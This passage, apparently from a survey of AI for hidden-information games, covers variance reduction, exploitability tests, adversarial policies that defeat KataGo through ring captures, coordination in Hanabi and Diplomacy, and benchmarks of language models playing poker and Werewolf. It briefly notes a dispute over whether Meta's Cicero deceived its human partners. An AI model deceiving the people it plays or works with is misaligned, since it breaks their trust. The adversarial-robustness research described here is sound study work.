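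The adjustments for the three cards add up to zero, so they don't change the long-run average. This would be true even if the estimated values were wrong, because AIVAT compares each estimate with the average of the same estimates. Bad estimates only remove less noise. In no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues used estimates from a very crude abstraction, and AIVAT still cut the standard deviation by 68%. The number of hands a match needs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell to about a tenth.

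AIVAT also removed much of the luck from DeepStack's match result. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that AIVAT reduced the noise even more in that match.

### How convincing is 15 to 1?

Ataraxos played only 20 games in its series against Niemeijer, but it won 15 of them, lost one and drew four. If each player were equally likely to win each of the 16 games that weren't drawn, there would be 2^16 = 65,536 equally likely sequences of wins and losses. In one of them Ataraxos wins every game, and in 16 it loses exactly one, so the chance of a result at least this good is 17/65,536, or about 0.00026. By the same calculation, an equal player would have about a 28% chance of doing at least as well as Ataraxos did in its first Barrage series against Niemeijer, with 26 wins and 21 losses.

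The test for the main series rules out equal strength more clearly than it shows how much stronger Ataraxos is. Even if Ataraxos won only 74% of decisive games in the long run, it would have a 5% chance of winning at least 15 of 16.

The calculation also assumes that the games were independent, which Sokota and colleagues say was far from true. Niemeijer could study each game and change his approach for the next. If he had found a weakness in the fifth game, he could have used it in all the later ones, so the results would have come in runs, which make one-sided scores more likely. In an extreme case where 16 games came in four groups and every game in a group had the same result, a player would have a one in 16 chance of winning every game against an equal opponent, the same as winning four coin tosses.

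Only the human could adapt during this match, which should have helped him. He may also have lost some games by trying ideas he would not have risked against a person. The 0.00026 figure is therefore not an exact probability, but luck remains an implausible explanation for the result.

The same caution applies to longer records. Straka and colleagues point out that their agent's ten first places in the weekly Generals.io standings are one continuous record, not ten separate tests.

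### Looking one action ahead for weaknesses

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in games such as nine-cell Dark Hex, and even in limit hold'em. No-limit hold'em is far too large, because a best response must specify an action in every situation the adversary might face. Search makes the problem harder, because the program's policy in each situation doesn't exist until the program computes it.

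Any opponent's average winnings against a program give a lower bound on what a perfect adversary would win. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) built a simple opponent for this purpose, called local best response (LBR). LBR can look up how the program would play every possible hand. After each of the program's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the program holds each hand. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets afterward and that the program folds immediately or not at all.

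For example, suppose the pot contains 10 chips and LBR would win 40% of the time if both players checked to the end. Checking is worth 4 chips. Suppose a bet of 10 would make the program fold half the time, and LBR would beat the remaining hands 30% of the time. The bet is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 chips,

so LBR bets.

Lisý and Bowling tested four abstraction-based programs from the annual computer poker competition, including those that placed second and third in 2016. They also tested a program that distinguished all cards but considered only a few bet sizes. The table shows LBR's winnings in milli-big-blinds per hand when it only checked or called in the first two betting rounds.

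| Program | LBR bets only the pot or all its chips | LBR chooses from 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| All cards distinguished | −536 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses only 750 milli-big-blinds per hand, so all four competition programs would lose less to a perfect adversary by folding every hand. Yet the top three programs of 2016 had finished within 24 milli-big-blinds of each other, and Slumbot had beaten Act1 even though Act1 was less exploitable by this test. Student of Games and VRPO later beat Slumbot by margins that are tiny next to the 3,763 that LBR won from the 2016 version, so we can infer little from those margins about how exploitable either winner is.

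Most of the weakness came from merging similar hands. LBR won thousands of milli-big-blinds even when it used bet sizes that the programs' abstractions almost always included.

A poor result for LBR doesn't show that a program is safe. Against the program that distinguished all cards, LBR lost 536 with the restricted bets, though a true best response with the same bets would have won 90. LBR also earns less than it could against a player who always calls, because it is shortsighted. The best reply is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything on the better half of hands. With 200 big blinds at stake and a 75% chance of winning those bets, this earns ½ × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR bets as soon as it is ahead and earns only 34.

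### Training an adversary against a frozen program

LBR relies on poker's short hands and manageable number of possible holdings. A more general approach is to freeze the program and train another one to beat it. Because the frozen program doesn't change, the adversary faces an ordinary single-player learning problem and avoids cycling. The adversary's winnings again give only a lower bound on exploitability, so a failed attack may only mean that the adversary trained badly.

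The best-known results come from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The researchers trained an adversary that started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with weak early versions. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies during its own search, but it couldn't inspect the network's parameters.

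The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary.

This adversary exploits a deeper flaw. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring, which in Go means occupying every empty point next to it. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. With 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, KataGo lost 97% of its games. With 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72%.

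The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to win.

### Repairs that did not hold

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary almost never won, but training it further restored much of its success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions and tried two other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different kind of network, to test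 whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

| Go program | Attack | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
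| KataGo after nine rounds | final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The other attacks all use rings of stones, and the differences between them hardly matter to a human defender.

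The defenses did make attacks harder. For example, the newly trained adversary in the table won only 4% of its games when its opponent used 4,096 simulations. Learning to resist a known attack also took relatively little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. But KataGo did not learn a general understanding of rings that would cover the next variant.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program whose only opponent shares its blind spots is unlikely to explore positions that would expose them. The transformer result makes the network design a less likely cause, but it doesn't show whether the problem comes from self-play or from some broader limitation of neural networks.

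### What carries over to hidden information

KataGo's network incorrectly evaluates a kind of position that rarely came up in its own games. This weakness is unrelated to bluffing or choosing actions in the right proportions, because every Go position has a best move that needs no randomness. Stratego and poker networks also learn mostly from their own games, so they could have the same kind of weakness, in addition to playing actions with the wrong frequencies.

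Such weaknesses may be harder to exploit in Stratego, because an attacker can't see most of the enemy pieces and a program that randomizes its setups and moves is harder to lead into a prepared trap. Training methods also differ, and both Go papers suggest that CFR, DeepNash's regularization or a population of opponents might produce more robust programs than KataGo's kind of self-play. Neither paper tests this.

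Matches with people can't establish that an agent has no exploitable flaws. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these flaws before their adversaries did. Niemeijer and Mithraaaa found no reliable way to win, but this is therefore weaker evidence than a failed attack by a well-trained adversary would be. The code for Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent is public, so other researchers could attempt such attacks.

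### When ratings go wrong

The ring adversary also exposes a problem with Elo ratings. Elo gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference d between two players' numbers:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 97% score against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 Elo points above it. Amateurs beat the adversary, so they should be rated higher still, but KataGo easily beats amateurs. No set of ratings can fit all three results.

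Cycles also make ratings depend on who else is playing, so changing the mix of opponents can reverse a ranking even if nobody plays differently. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. If each plays the others equally often, all three get the same rating, and Elo wrongly predicts even games. If nearly all games are against players like C, B ends up about 147 points above C and A about 147 below. Elo then predicts that B will score 84% against A, but B scores 30%.

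Rudolph and colleagues therefore consider direct matches an unsatisfactory way to compare learning algorithms, especially when each paper chooses its own opponents. They think relying on these matches may also have made it harder to find good settings for PPO, since a change that helps against one opponent can hurt against another.

Ratings also depend on how much weight they give recent games. Straka and colleagues recomputed Elo ratings from all 173,776 ranked Generals.io games played during their agent's two months online. After each game, a player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and expected score, so a larger K gives recent games more weight. The agent came first with every K they tried, by 137 to 156 points. But the estimated chance that some other player was rated at least as high rose from 0.3% with K = 10 to 6% with K = 20 and 25% with K = 40. With K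 = 40, a rating reflects only about the last ten games, so luck often inflates the rating of at least one of the 14,616 players.

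## Partners, alliances and games for more than two

Two-player poker, Stratego and Generals.io are two-player zero-sum games, and most of the guarantees described so far depend on that. In such a game, every equilibrium has the same value, and the players don't have to agree on which one to follow. For example, the first player in Kuhn poker can pick any α between 0 and 1/3 without telling the second player, and their policies still form an equilibrium worth −1/18 to the first player. Neither property is guaranteed when players share interests, or when there are more than two of them.

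### Equilibria that don't mix

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two partners each choose one of three actions at the same time and receive the same payoff. We can call the actions left, right and stop, as if two drivers were meeting on a narrow road:

| | Left | Right | Stop |
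|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Right | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both players choose left, or both choose right, they are at an equilibrium worth 2. Both choosing stop is also an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing alone, but it is worth only 1. A program that trains with a copy of itself will usually settle on left or right. If one program has learned left and another has learned right, they lose 2 when they meet, although each follows an equilibrium policy. In a large population divided equally between the two, the average result is 0, which is less than the 1 they would get if everyone chose stop.

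The problem remains in purely competitive games with three players. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays one chip to each of them. All three tossing a coin to decide is an equilibrium, and so is all three always choosing heads. Everyone breaks even on average in both. But a player who tosses a coin while the other two always choose heads will differ from them half the time, and lose one chip per round on average. This happens without any conspiracy, because the other two are just following a different equilibrium.

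Equilibria are also harder to find in these games. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding them in two-player games that are not zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when a dummy player is added to absorb the gains and losses.

### Pluribus

Because of these problems, Brown and Sandholm aimed to beat elite professionals consistently at six-player no-limit hold'em, with or without theoretical guarantees, rather than to find an equilibrium. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* describes their 2019 program, Pluribus.

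Pluribus computed a blueprint strategy through self-play, using Monte Carlo CFR on an abstraction of the game and no records of human play. This took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Pluribus generally follows the blueprint in the first betting round and searches during play in later rounds.

Like DeepStack, Pluribus usually stops its search before the end of the hand, but a value network like DeepStack's requires more computation with every added player. Pluribus instead lets each player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. If the program's strategy is lopsided, opponents in the search can switch to a continuation that exploits it.

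Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two ways, each over 10,000 hands. They used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck.

| Test | Opponents | Winnings, milli-big-blinds per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five humans | five at a time from a pool of 13 professionals | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one human | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, 5,000 hands each | 32 | 15 |

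The margins are large for this form of poker, but only about two standard errors above zero. The result against Ferguson alone, 25 with a standard error of 20, could easily be luck. The opponents were strong, though. All 13 professionals in the first test had won more than a million dollars at poker, and Elias held the record for World Poker Tour titles, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

CFR still keeps each player's regret low in a six-player game, but low regret no longer implies an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium strategy would not protect a player from losses. Pluribus probably succeeded because poker gives players few reasons to cooperate. The organizers paid the professionals according to their individual results, so the match did not test how much opponents could win by working together.

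### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. The players build five stacks of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they add. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one color or rank. Hints are limited, and three wrong plays end the game.

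Experienced teams therefore agree on extra meanings for their hints. Programs that train with copies of themselves also develop such conventions, but other players don't know them. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that hinted a certain color to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another program trained by the same method took that hint as an instruction to play the second card.

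Researchers measure how much a program depends on familiar partners by comparing its self-play score, earned with copies of itself, with its cross-play score, earned with programs from separate training runs. Hu and colleagues trained 12 programs with a leading self-play method. The programs averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own copies and 2.52 with each other.

### Other-play

Their remedy relies on the fact that the colors in Hanabi are interchangeable. In other-play, the program still trains with itself, but the colors are shuffled separately for each player. One player's blue may be the other's red, so a rule such as "a blue hint means discard" no longer works, and training favors conventions that survive the shuffling. Formally, other-play looks for the policy that maximizes

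E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where J is the team's average score, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabeling that leaves the rules unchanged. In the driving game, relabeling swaps left and right half the time. Always choosing left then earns 2 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of 0, while stopping earns 1.

Hu and colleagues give a similar example with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. If both choose at random among the nine, they score 0.11 on average, so they should both pull the tenth, a choice that self-play would never produce.

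In two-player Hanabi, they tested other-play with and without an extra training task, which was to predict whether each card was playable or could be discarded:

| Training method | With its own copies | With separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

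Other-play made the programs much more compatible while barely weakening their own teamwork. It did not remove every private convention. One program used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colors does not disrupt that convention.

They then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with their best other-play program and one with a self-play program. The people averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. They did better with the other-play program on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. Unlike the self-play programs that scored 2.52, this one averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seeds, so a good cross-play score does not ensure that people will understand a program.

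### Randomness instead of relabeling

Other-play requires as input the relabelings that leave the game unchanged. Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary PPO can often do without this information if its entropy bonus is large enough. In the driving game, for example, left and right each earn 1/3 on average against a partner who chooses at random, while stopping earns 1. A large bonus keeps both players close to random, so stopping continues to earn more on average and remains the most likely action. After training, the program always plays its most likely action.

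They proved that above some level of the bonus, all training runs end at the same policy, assuming a table of probabilities and infinitely small learning steps. In the driving game, that level lies between 1.0 and 1.2. Their Hanabi programs used neural networks, and a bonus of 0.05 (0.08 with five players) had a similar effect:

| Players | Bonus of 0.01: own copies | Bonus of 0.01: separately trained | Larger bonus: own copies | Larger bonus: separately trained |
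|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player cross-play score was higher than any earlier specialized method's. The default settings seem to have made PPO look weaker than it is, as in Rudolph and colleagues' tests on zero-sum games.

The method fails when good coordination requires a player to rely on the partner. In one test game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can send one of two signals with no fixed meaning, give up points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. If showing the animal uses up 3 points, a large bonus leads Alice to show it, and the team earns 7. If it uses up 8, showing the animal would still earn 2, but Alice learns to end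 the game for 1 point because Bob's guesses are too random to make showing it worthwhile.

### Playing with people

Programs that cooperate well with each other may still cooperate poorly with people. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes another method for avoiding private conventions. In three-player Hanabi, its simplest version scored 20.41 with separately trained partners, while other-play scored 17.36. When teamed with a bot that imitates human players, the two methods scored only 13.10 and 12.18, respectively.

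Data from human games helps programs cooperate with people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two Hanabi programs built on models of human play did better with unfamiliar human partners than did human experts, who had each played the game for more than 500 hours. The experts did better than the programs when paired with other experts, although the groups were small and the scores noisy. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues still describe coordination with people as an open problem in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). They built substitute partners from a large set of human games so that others can test programs without recruiting human players, and released only 3,079 games for training.

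The Hanabi version of Ataraxos does not address this problem. Sokota and colleagues report record average scores of 24.65 with two players, 24.86 with three, 24.85 with four and 24.41 with five. Search helped most with five players, where it raised the share of perfect games from 27% to 58%. But every player in these teams was a copy of the same program, and they trained together, so they shared a convention. The scores don't show how well Ataraxos would play with a stranger.

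### Dou dizhu: two against one

In dou dizhu, one player, the landlord, starts with more cards and plays alone against two peasants. The first player to get rid of all their cards wins, and the peasants win or lose together. Because the peasants can't see each other's hands and can communicate only through the cards they play, they can't be treated as a single player, so the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply.

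Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against PerfectDou and its predecessor, DouZero. One program played the landlord and the other played both peasants. They then swapped sides and replayed the same deal. The table gives the average winnings in points per game.

| | Against PerfectDou | Against DouZero |
|---|---|---|
| Ataraxos | 0.199 | 0.350 |
| Ataraxos without search | 0.152 | 0.286 |
| PerfectDou | – | 0.142 |

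The standard errors are at most 0.016, so Ataraxos was clearly ahead of both. The result without search comes from an earlier evaluation and matches the one Fan and Farina reported for VRPO, so it is apparently the same result and not a second confirmation.

The researchers suggest that search especially helps the peasants coordinate. Against the version without search, adding search gained the peasants 0.120 points and the landlord 0.095. The standard error on each score was about 0.035, so the difference between these gains could be due to chance, and against PerfectDou the two gains were nearly equal. Both peasants were copies of the same program, as in the Hanabi teams.

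### Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of a map of Europe with 34 supply centers, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time, so the hidden information is what the others are about to do. A unit can move, hold its position, or support another unit, including another player's. Support for a unit's move is wasted if that unit does something else, so alliances depend on each player correctly guessing what the others intend. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and must show their intentions through their moves.

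In Diplomacy, a player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that handles this many choices and learned from self-play without human games or reward shaping. One network proposes a small set of promising orders for each player, and regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among them, using a second network's estimates of the value of the resulting positions. DORA then makes small local changes to good orders and adds any that do better to the set. Both networks learn from the results.

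DORA became superhuman in a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which has the same map and the same enormous number of possible orders as the full game. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the other players. A program based on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did badly against six programs based on human games. DORA had learned to play well with players like itself. Bakhtin and colleagues took these results as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria.

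Starting self-play with a program that imitates human players helps, but the program still drifts from human conventions as it trains, which makes it a worse ally.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept the human influence throughout training. Each player maximizes

u(π) − λ KL(π‖τ)

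where u is the expected score and τ is a policy that imitates people. This resembles the magnet in magnetic mirror descent, with human play in place of random play. Suppose people support an ally 80% of the time and attack it 20% of the time, and attacking would raise the score by 0.1. Once the calculation has converged, the probability of each action is proportional to τ · e^(u/λ). With λ = 1, the player attacks 22% of the time, with λ = 0.1 about 40%, and with λ = 0.01 nearly always.

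Their program, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mix of types with different values of λ, some closer to ordinary human play and some more calculating, while it plays with a low λ itself. This lets it look for the best response to people without assuming that they play like a computer.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus through self-play combined with a model of how people play. They tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six humans, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they came first and third in an Elo rating of all participants.

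### Cicero and the need for language

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before every turn. A program could invent its own code by talking to copies of itself, but Bakhtin and colleagues point out that it would almost certainly not learn English this way.

Meta's Cicero, announced in *Science* in 2022, negotiates using a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. On each turn, a planning module predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and keeps these predictions close to human play by much the same method as Diplodocus. The module chooses Cicero's own moves and moves to seek from a partner, and the language model writes messages that fit this plan. Other models filter out messages that make no sense or would damage Cicero's position.

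In 40 anonymous games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Whether it deceived its partners in those games is disputed.

Human data gave Cicero information that no amount of self-play could have provided. In the driving game, a program can work out from the rules that both drivers should go left or both should go right. But the rules treat the two sides identically, so even a program with unlimited computing power can't work out from them which side other drivers use. It has to learn that from the drivers themselves or from records of people like them, or else stop and accept the lower payoff.

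## Language models that play and learn hidden-information games

In Cicero, a language model wrote the messages and a planning module chose the moves. Researchers now also ask general-purpose language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, to choose the moves themselves. These models learn by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, most of it written by people. According to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), that text includes poker strategy books, forum discussions, expert commentary and analyses from solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies.

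A language model that plays poker has not learned the game from the rules alone. In Kuhn poker, CFR learns to bluff with a jack one time in three because other frequencies lose chips, while a language model may give the same answer because it was in its training data. The model's parameters also normally stay fixed while it plays, so it retains nothing from a lost hand after the session ends.

### Ten models and 900,000 hands

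Game Arena is a public platform where language models play games against each other. Google DeepMind launched it with Kaggle, a data science competition site. Kelly (2026) announced the addition of poker and Werewolf in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a full tournament of two-player no-limit hold'em among ten models available in February 2026.

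At each decision, a model reads a description of its cards, the shared cards, the chips and the betting, and replies with one action. The prompt tells it to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent's habits. That instruction helps only a player who already knows what equilibrium play in poker looks like. The models play in blocks of 100 hands and can read the history of the current block, including both players' cards from every finished hand.

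Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, so neither could gain much from being dealt better cards. Each model played 180,000 hands in total. The table shows their results converted to milli-big-blinds per hand.

| Model | Winnings | Hands in which it chose to put chips in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +466 | 96% |
| o3 | +297 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +271 | 92% |
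| Claude Opus 4.5 | +176 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +128 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +55 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −101 | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −152 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −192 | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | −949 | 90% |

The number of hands is large enough to support most of this ranking. If a single hand has a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, as in the AIVAT tests, the standard error after 180,000 hands is about 31 milli-big-blinds, before any reduction from the repeated deals. An earlier online experiment, PokerBattle, had about 3,800 hands per model, which would give a standard error of about 211 milli-big-blinds. GPT-5.2 beat all nine opponents, and its 95% interval does not overlap with any other model's. The order of close neighbors, such as the two Claude models, is less certain.

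But winnings in a tournament depend on who else is playing. GPT-5 mini accounted for 68% of the combined losses of the four losing models, and Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against it. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it came third because it won so much in its good matchups.

The best models played nearly every hand, but so did GPT-5 mini, which lost by far the most. Gemini 3 Pro folded too often to match the best models.

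### Against a near-equilibrium opponent

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against a program that plays close to equilibrium, instead of against each other. The program, GTO Wizard AI, is owned by a poker training company. It learned from self-play over hundreds of millions of hands and also searches during play. It beat Slumbot by 194 milli-big-blinds per hand over 150,000 hands.

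Each model played 5,000 hands, and AIVAT removed much of the effect of luck from the results. Li and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in April and May 2026, both with a plain prompt and with a set of expert rules described below. All figures are in milli-big-blinds per hand, with one standard error.

| Player | Plain prompt | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
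| GPT-5.3 | −160 ± 30 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | −178 ± 37 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −223 ± 51 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 23 | – |
| Grok 4 | −600 ± 77 | – |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 131 | – |
| Always folds when possible | −646 ± 17 | – |
| Expert rules, no language model | – | −132 ± 19 |

Every language model lost, whereas Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual winnings at about 50. Even so, the models have improved very fast. GPT-4 lost twice as much as a player who always folds, and GPT-5.3, released two years and nine months later, lost about a quarter as much as that player.

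Against GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 did about as badly as a player who always folds, although it had finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in Game Arena. Players facing GTO Wizard AI had twice as many chips as in Game Arena and no history of earlier hands to learn from. A model can also win a lot from weak opponents while making mistakes that only a strong opponent punishes, so neither ranking can replace the other.

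Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 misread its own hand around 2% of the time, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Claude Opus 4.6 once had three fours but described its hand as a king and queen with no pair. When the shared cards included three fives, GPT-4 wrote that both players had five of a kind. A program like DeepStack can't make such mistakes because ordinary code keeps track of the cards.

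The models also seem to choose each action based only on the cards they hold, without considering what they would have done with other cards. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, for example, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who notices this can fold whenever GPT-5.3 raises again, much as the first player in Kuhn poker can fold every queen to a second player who never bluffs.

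GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponent, so the test doesn't detect when a model takes good actions with the wrong frequency. Provost and colleagues expect the models to be highly exploitable but did not measure how exploitable they are. An opponent that adapted could win much more than 132 milli-big-blinds per hand from GPT-5.5.

### Expert rules in the prompt

Li and colleagues suspected that the models had enough knowledge of poker but often applied the wrong principle to a given hand. In their system, PokerSkill, ordinary code first assigns the player's cards to one of 23 classes and the betting so far to one of about 60 patterns. It then gives the model only the advice that fits that situation.

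It also gives each hand one budget for attack and another for defense. A hand with the highest possible pair, for instance, can typically bet in two rounds and call in three. Each bet uses part of the budget, and larger bets use more. The code gives the model a short list of actions that the remaining budget allows, and the model chooses one.

This cut GPT-5.5's losses from 132 to 57. Using the same rules without a language model, and always taking the first action on the list, also lost 132, so the combination did better than either part alone. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model's judgment, because a better rule for choosing from the list might also have helped.

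Experienced players who had studied solver results wrote PokerSkill's strategy rules, including tables of how often to raise or fold each starting hand. The claim in the paper's full title, that language models can play expert-level poker "without training or solvers", therefore describes only what happens during play. PokerSkill is further than the plain prompt from learning from the game's rules alone, because it adds more human strategy to what the model has already read.

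Li and colleagues also note that all three models with PokerSkill lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot had, but they call this comparison indirect. Losing less to a common opponent does not show that one player would beat the other, and Slumbot played its match in 2022.

### Werewolf

Werewolf is a party game of lies and accusations, which suits language models. In the Game Arena version, the eight players are two secret werewolves, a Seer who can investigate other players, a Doctor who can protect them, and four ordinary villagers. At night, players with special roles act in secret. During the day, everyone talks and votes on whom to eliminate. The villagers try to identify the werewolves before too many villagers are eliminated.

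A player's result depends heavily on role and teammates, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 31,472 games to estimate how much each model contributed in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest, as they did in Game Arena's chess. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast hurt their teams when playing the Seer, perhaps because they could not share what they knew without arousing suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role.

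Gemini 3 Pro led in a game of persuasion but lost money at poker, and a single score for "strategic ability" would hide this difference. *Poker Arena* (2026) found similar differences within poker. It scored seven models on nine measures, and four of the models led on at least one measure.

These models played only with other language models, so the Werewolf ratings don't measure how well a model would persuade people or notice their lies. A similar problem appeared in Hanabi, where programs that worked very well with familiar partners often failed with unfamiliar ones.

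*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) notes another limitation of Game Arena, which is that it measures only outcomes such as wins, chips and votes. A villager who votes out a werewolf for a bad reason gets the same credit as one who worked out who the werewolf was. The paper instead studies what models believe about hidden information, using invented rules so that they can't rely on remembered strategy.

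### Training a language model on its own games

A language model can also learn from its own wins and losses. It plays both sides of a game, writing out its reasoning before each move. When the game ends, a policy-gradient update makes the winning side's text more likely and the losing side's less likely. Ataraxos starts from a random network, whereas a language model has already learned the language, the usual rules of common games and a good deal of strategy from human writing. Self-play adjusts that existing policy.

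*SPIRAL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning of this general kind to zero-sum games that last several turns, using environments from TextArena, a collection of text-based games. According to its full title, self-play "incentivizes reasoning", which suggests that a model could improve at problems outside these games by playing against itself.

To decide whether to call with a queen in Kuhn poker, a player has to list the possible cases, weigh them by probability and compare two averages. If training on games rewards a model for writing text that does this correctly, the model may do it more often, including in mathematics problems.

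A model's mathematics score could rise after training on games even if its reasoning had not improved, because training can also make it write longer answers or put its final answer in the expected place. A useful control would be to train the same model for just as long on games whose winners are chosen at random. Even if training on the real games raised the score more, it might be drawing out skills that the model had already learned from text, in which case the results of play would be only partly responsible for the higher score.

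Plain self-play tends to cycle through strategies when information is hidden, so a model could keep beating its recent copies without becoming harder to exploit. In Kuhn poker, researchers can check exactly how exploitable the model is by reading its action probabilities at the game's twelve information sets.

### Turning written rules into a program

Instead of choosing moves, a language model can write the simulator and leave the choice of moves to a search algorithm. Lehrach and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, propose this approach. Combined with the details in two later papers, it works as follows:

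1. The language model receives the rules in ordinary language, along with records of some sample games.
2. It writes a Python program that lists the legal actions, carries out the chosen one, says whose turn it is, shows each player what that player may see, and reports the result.
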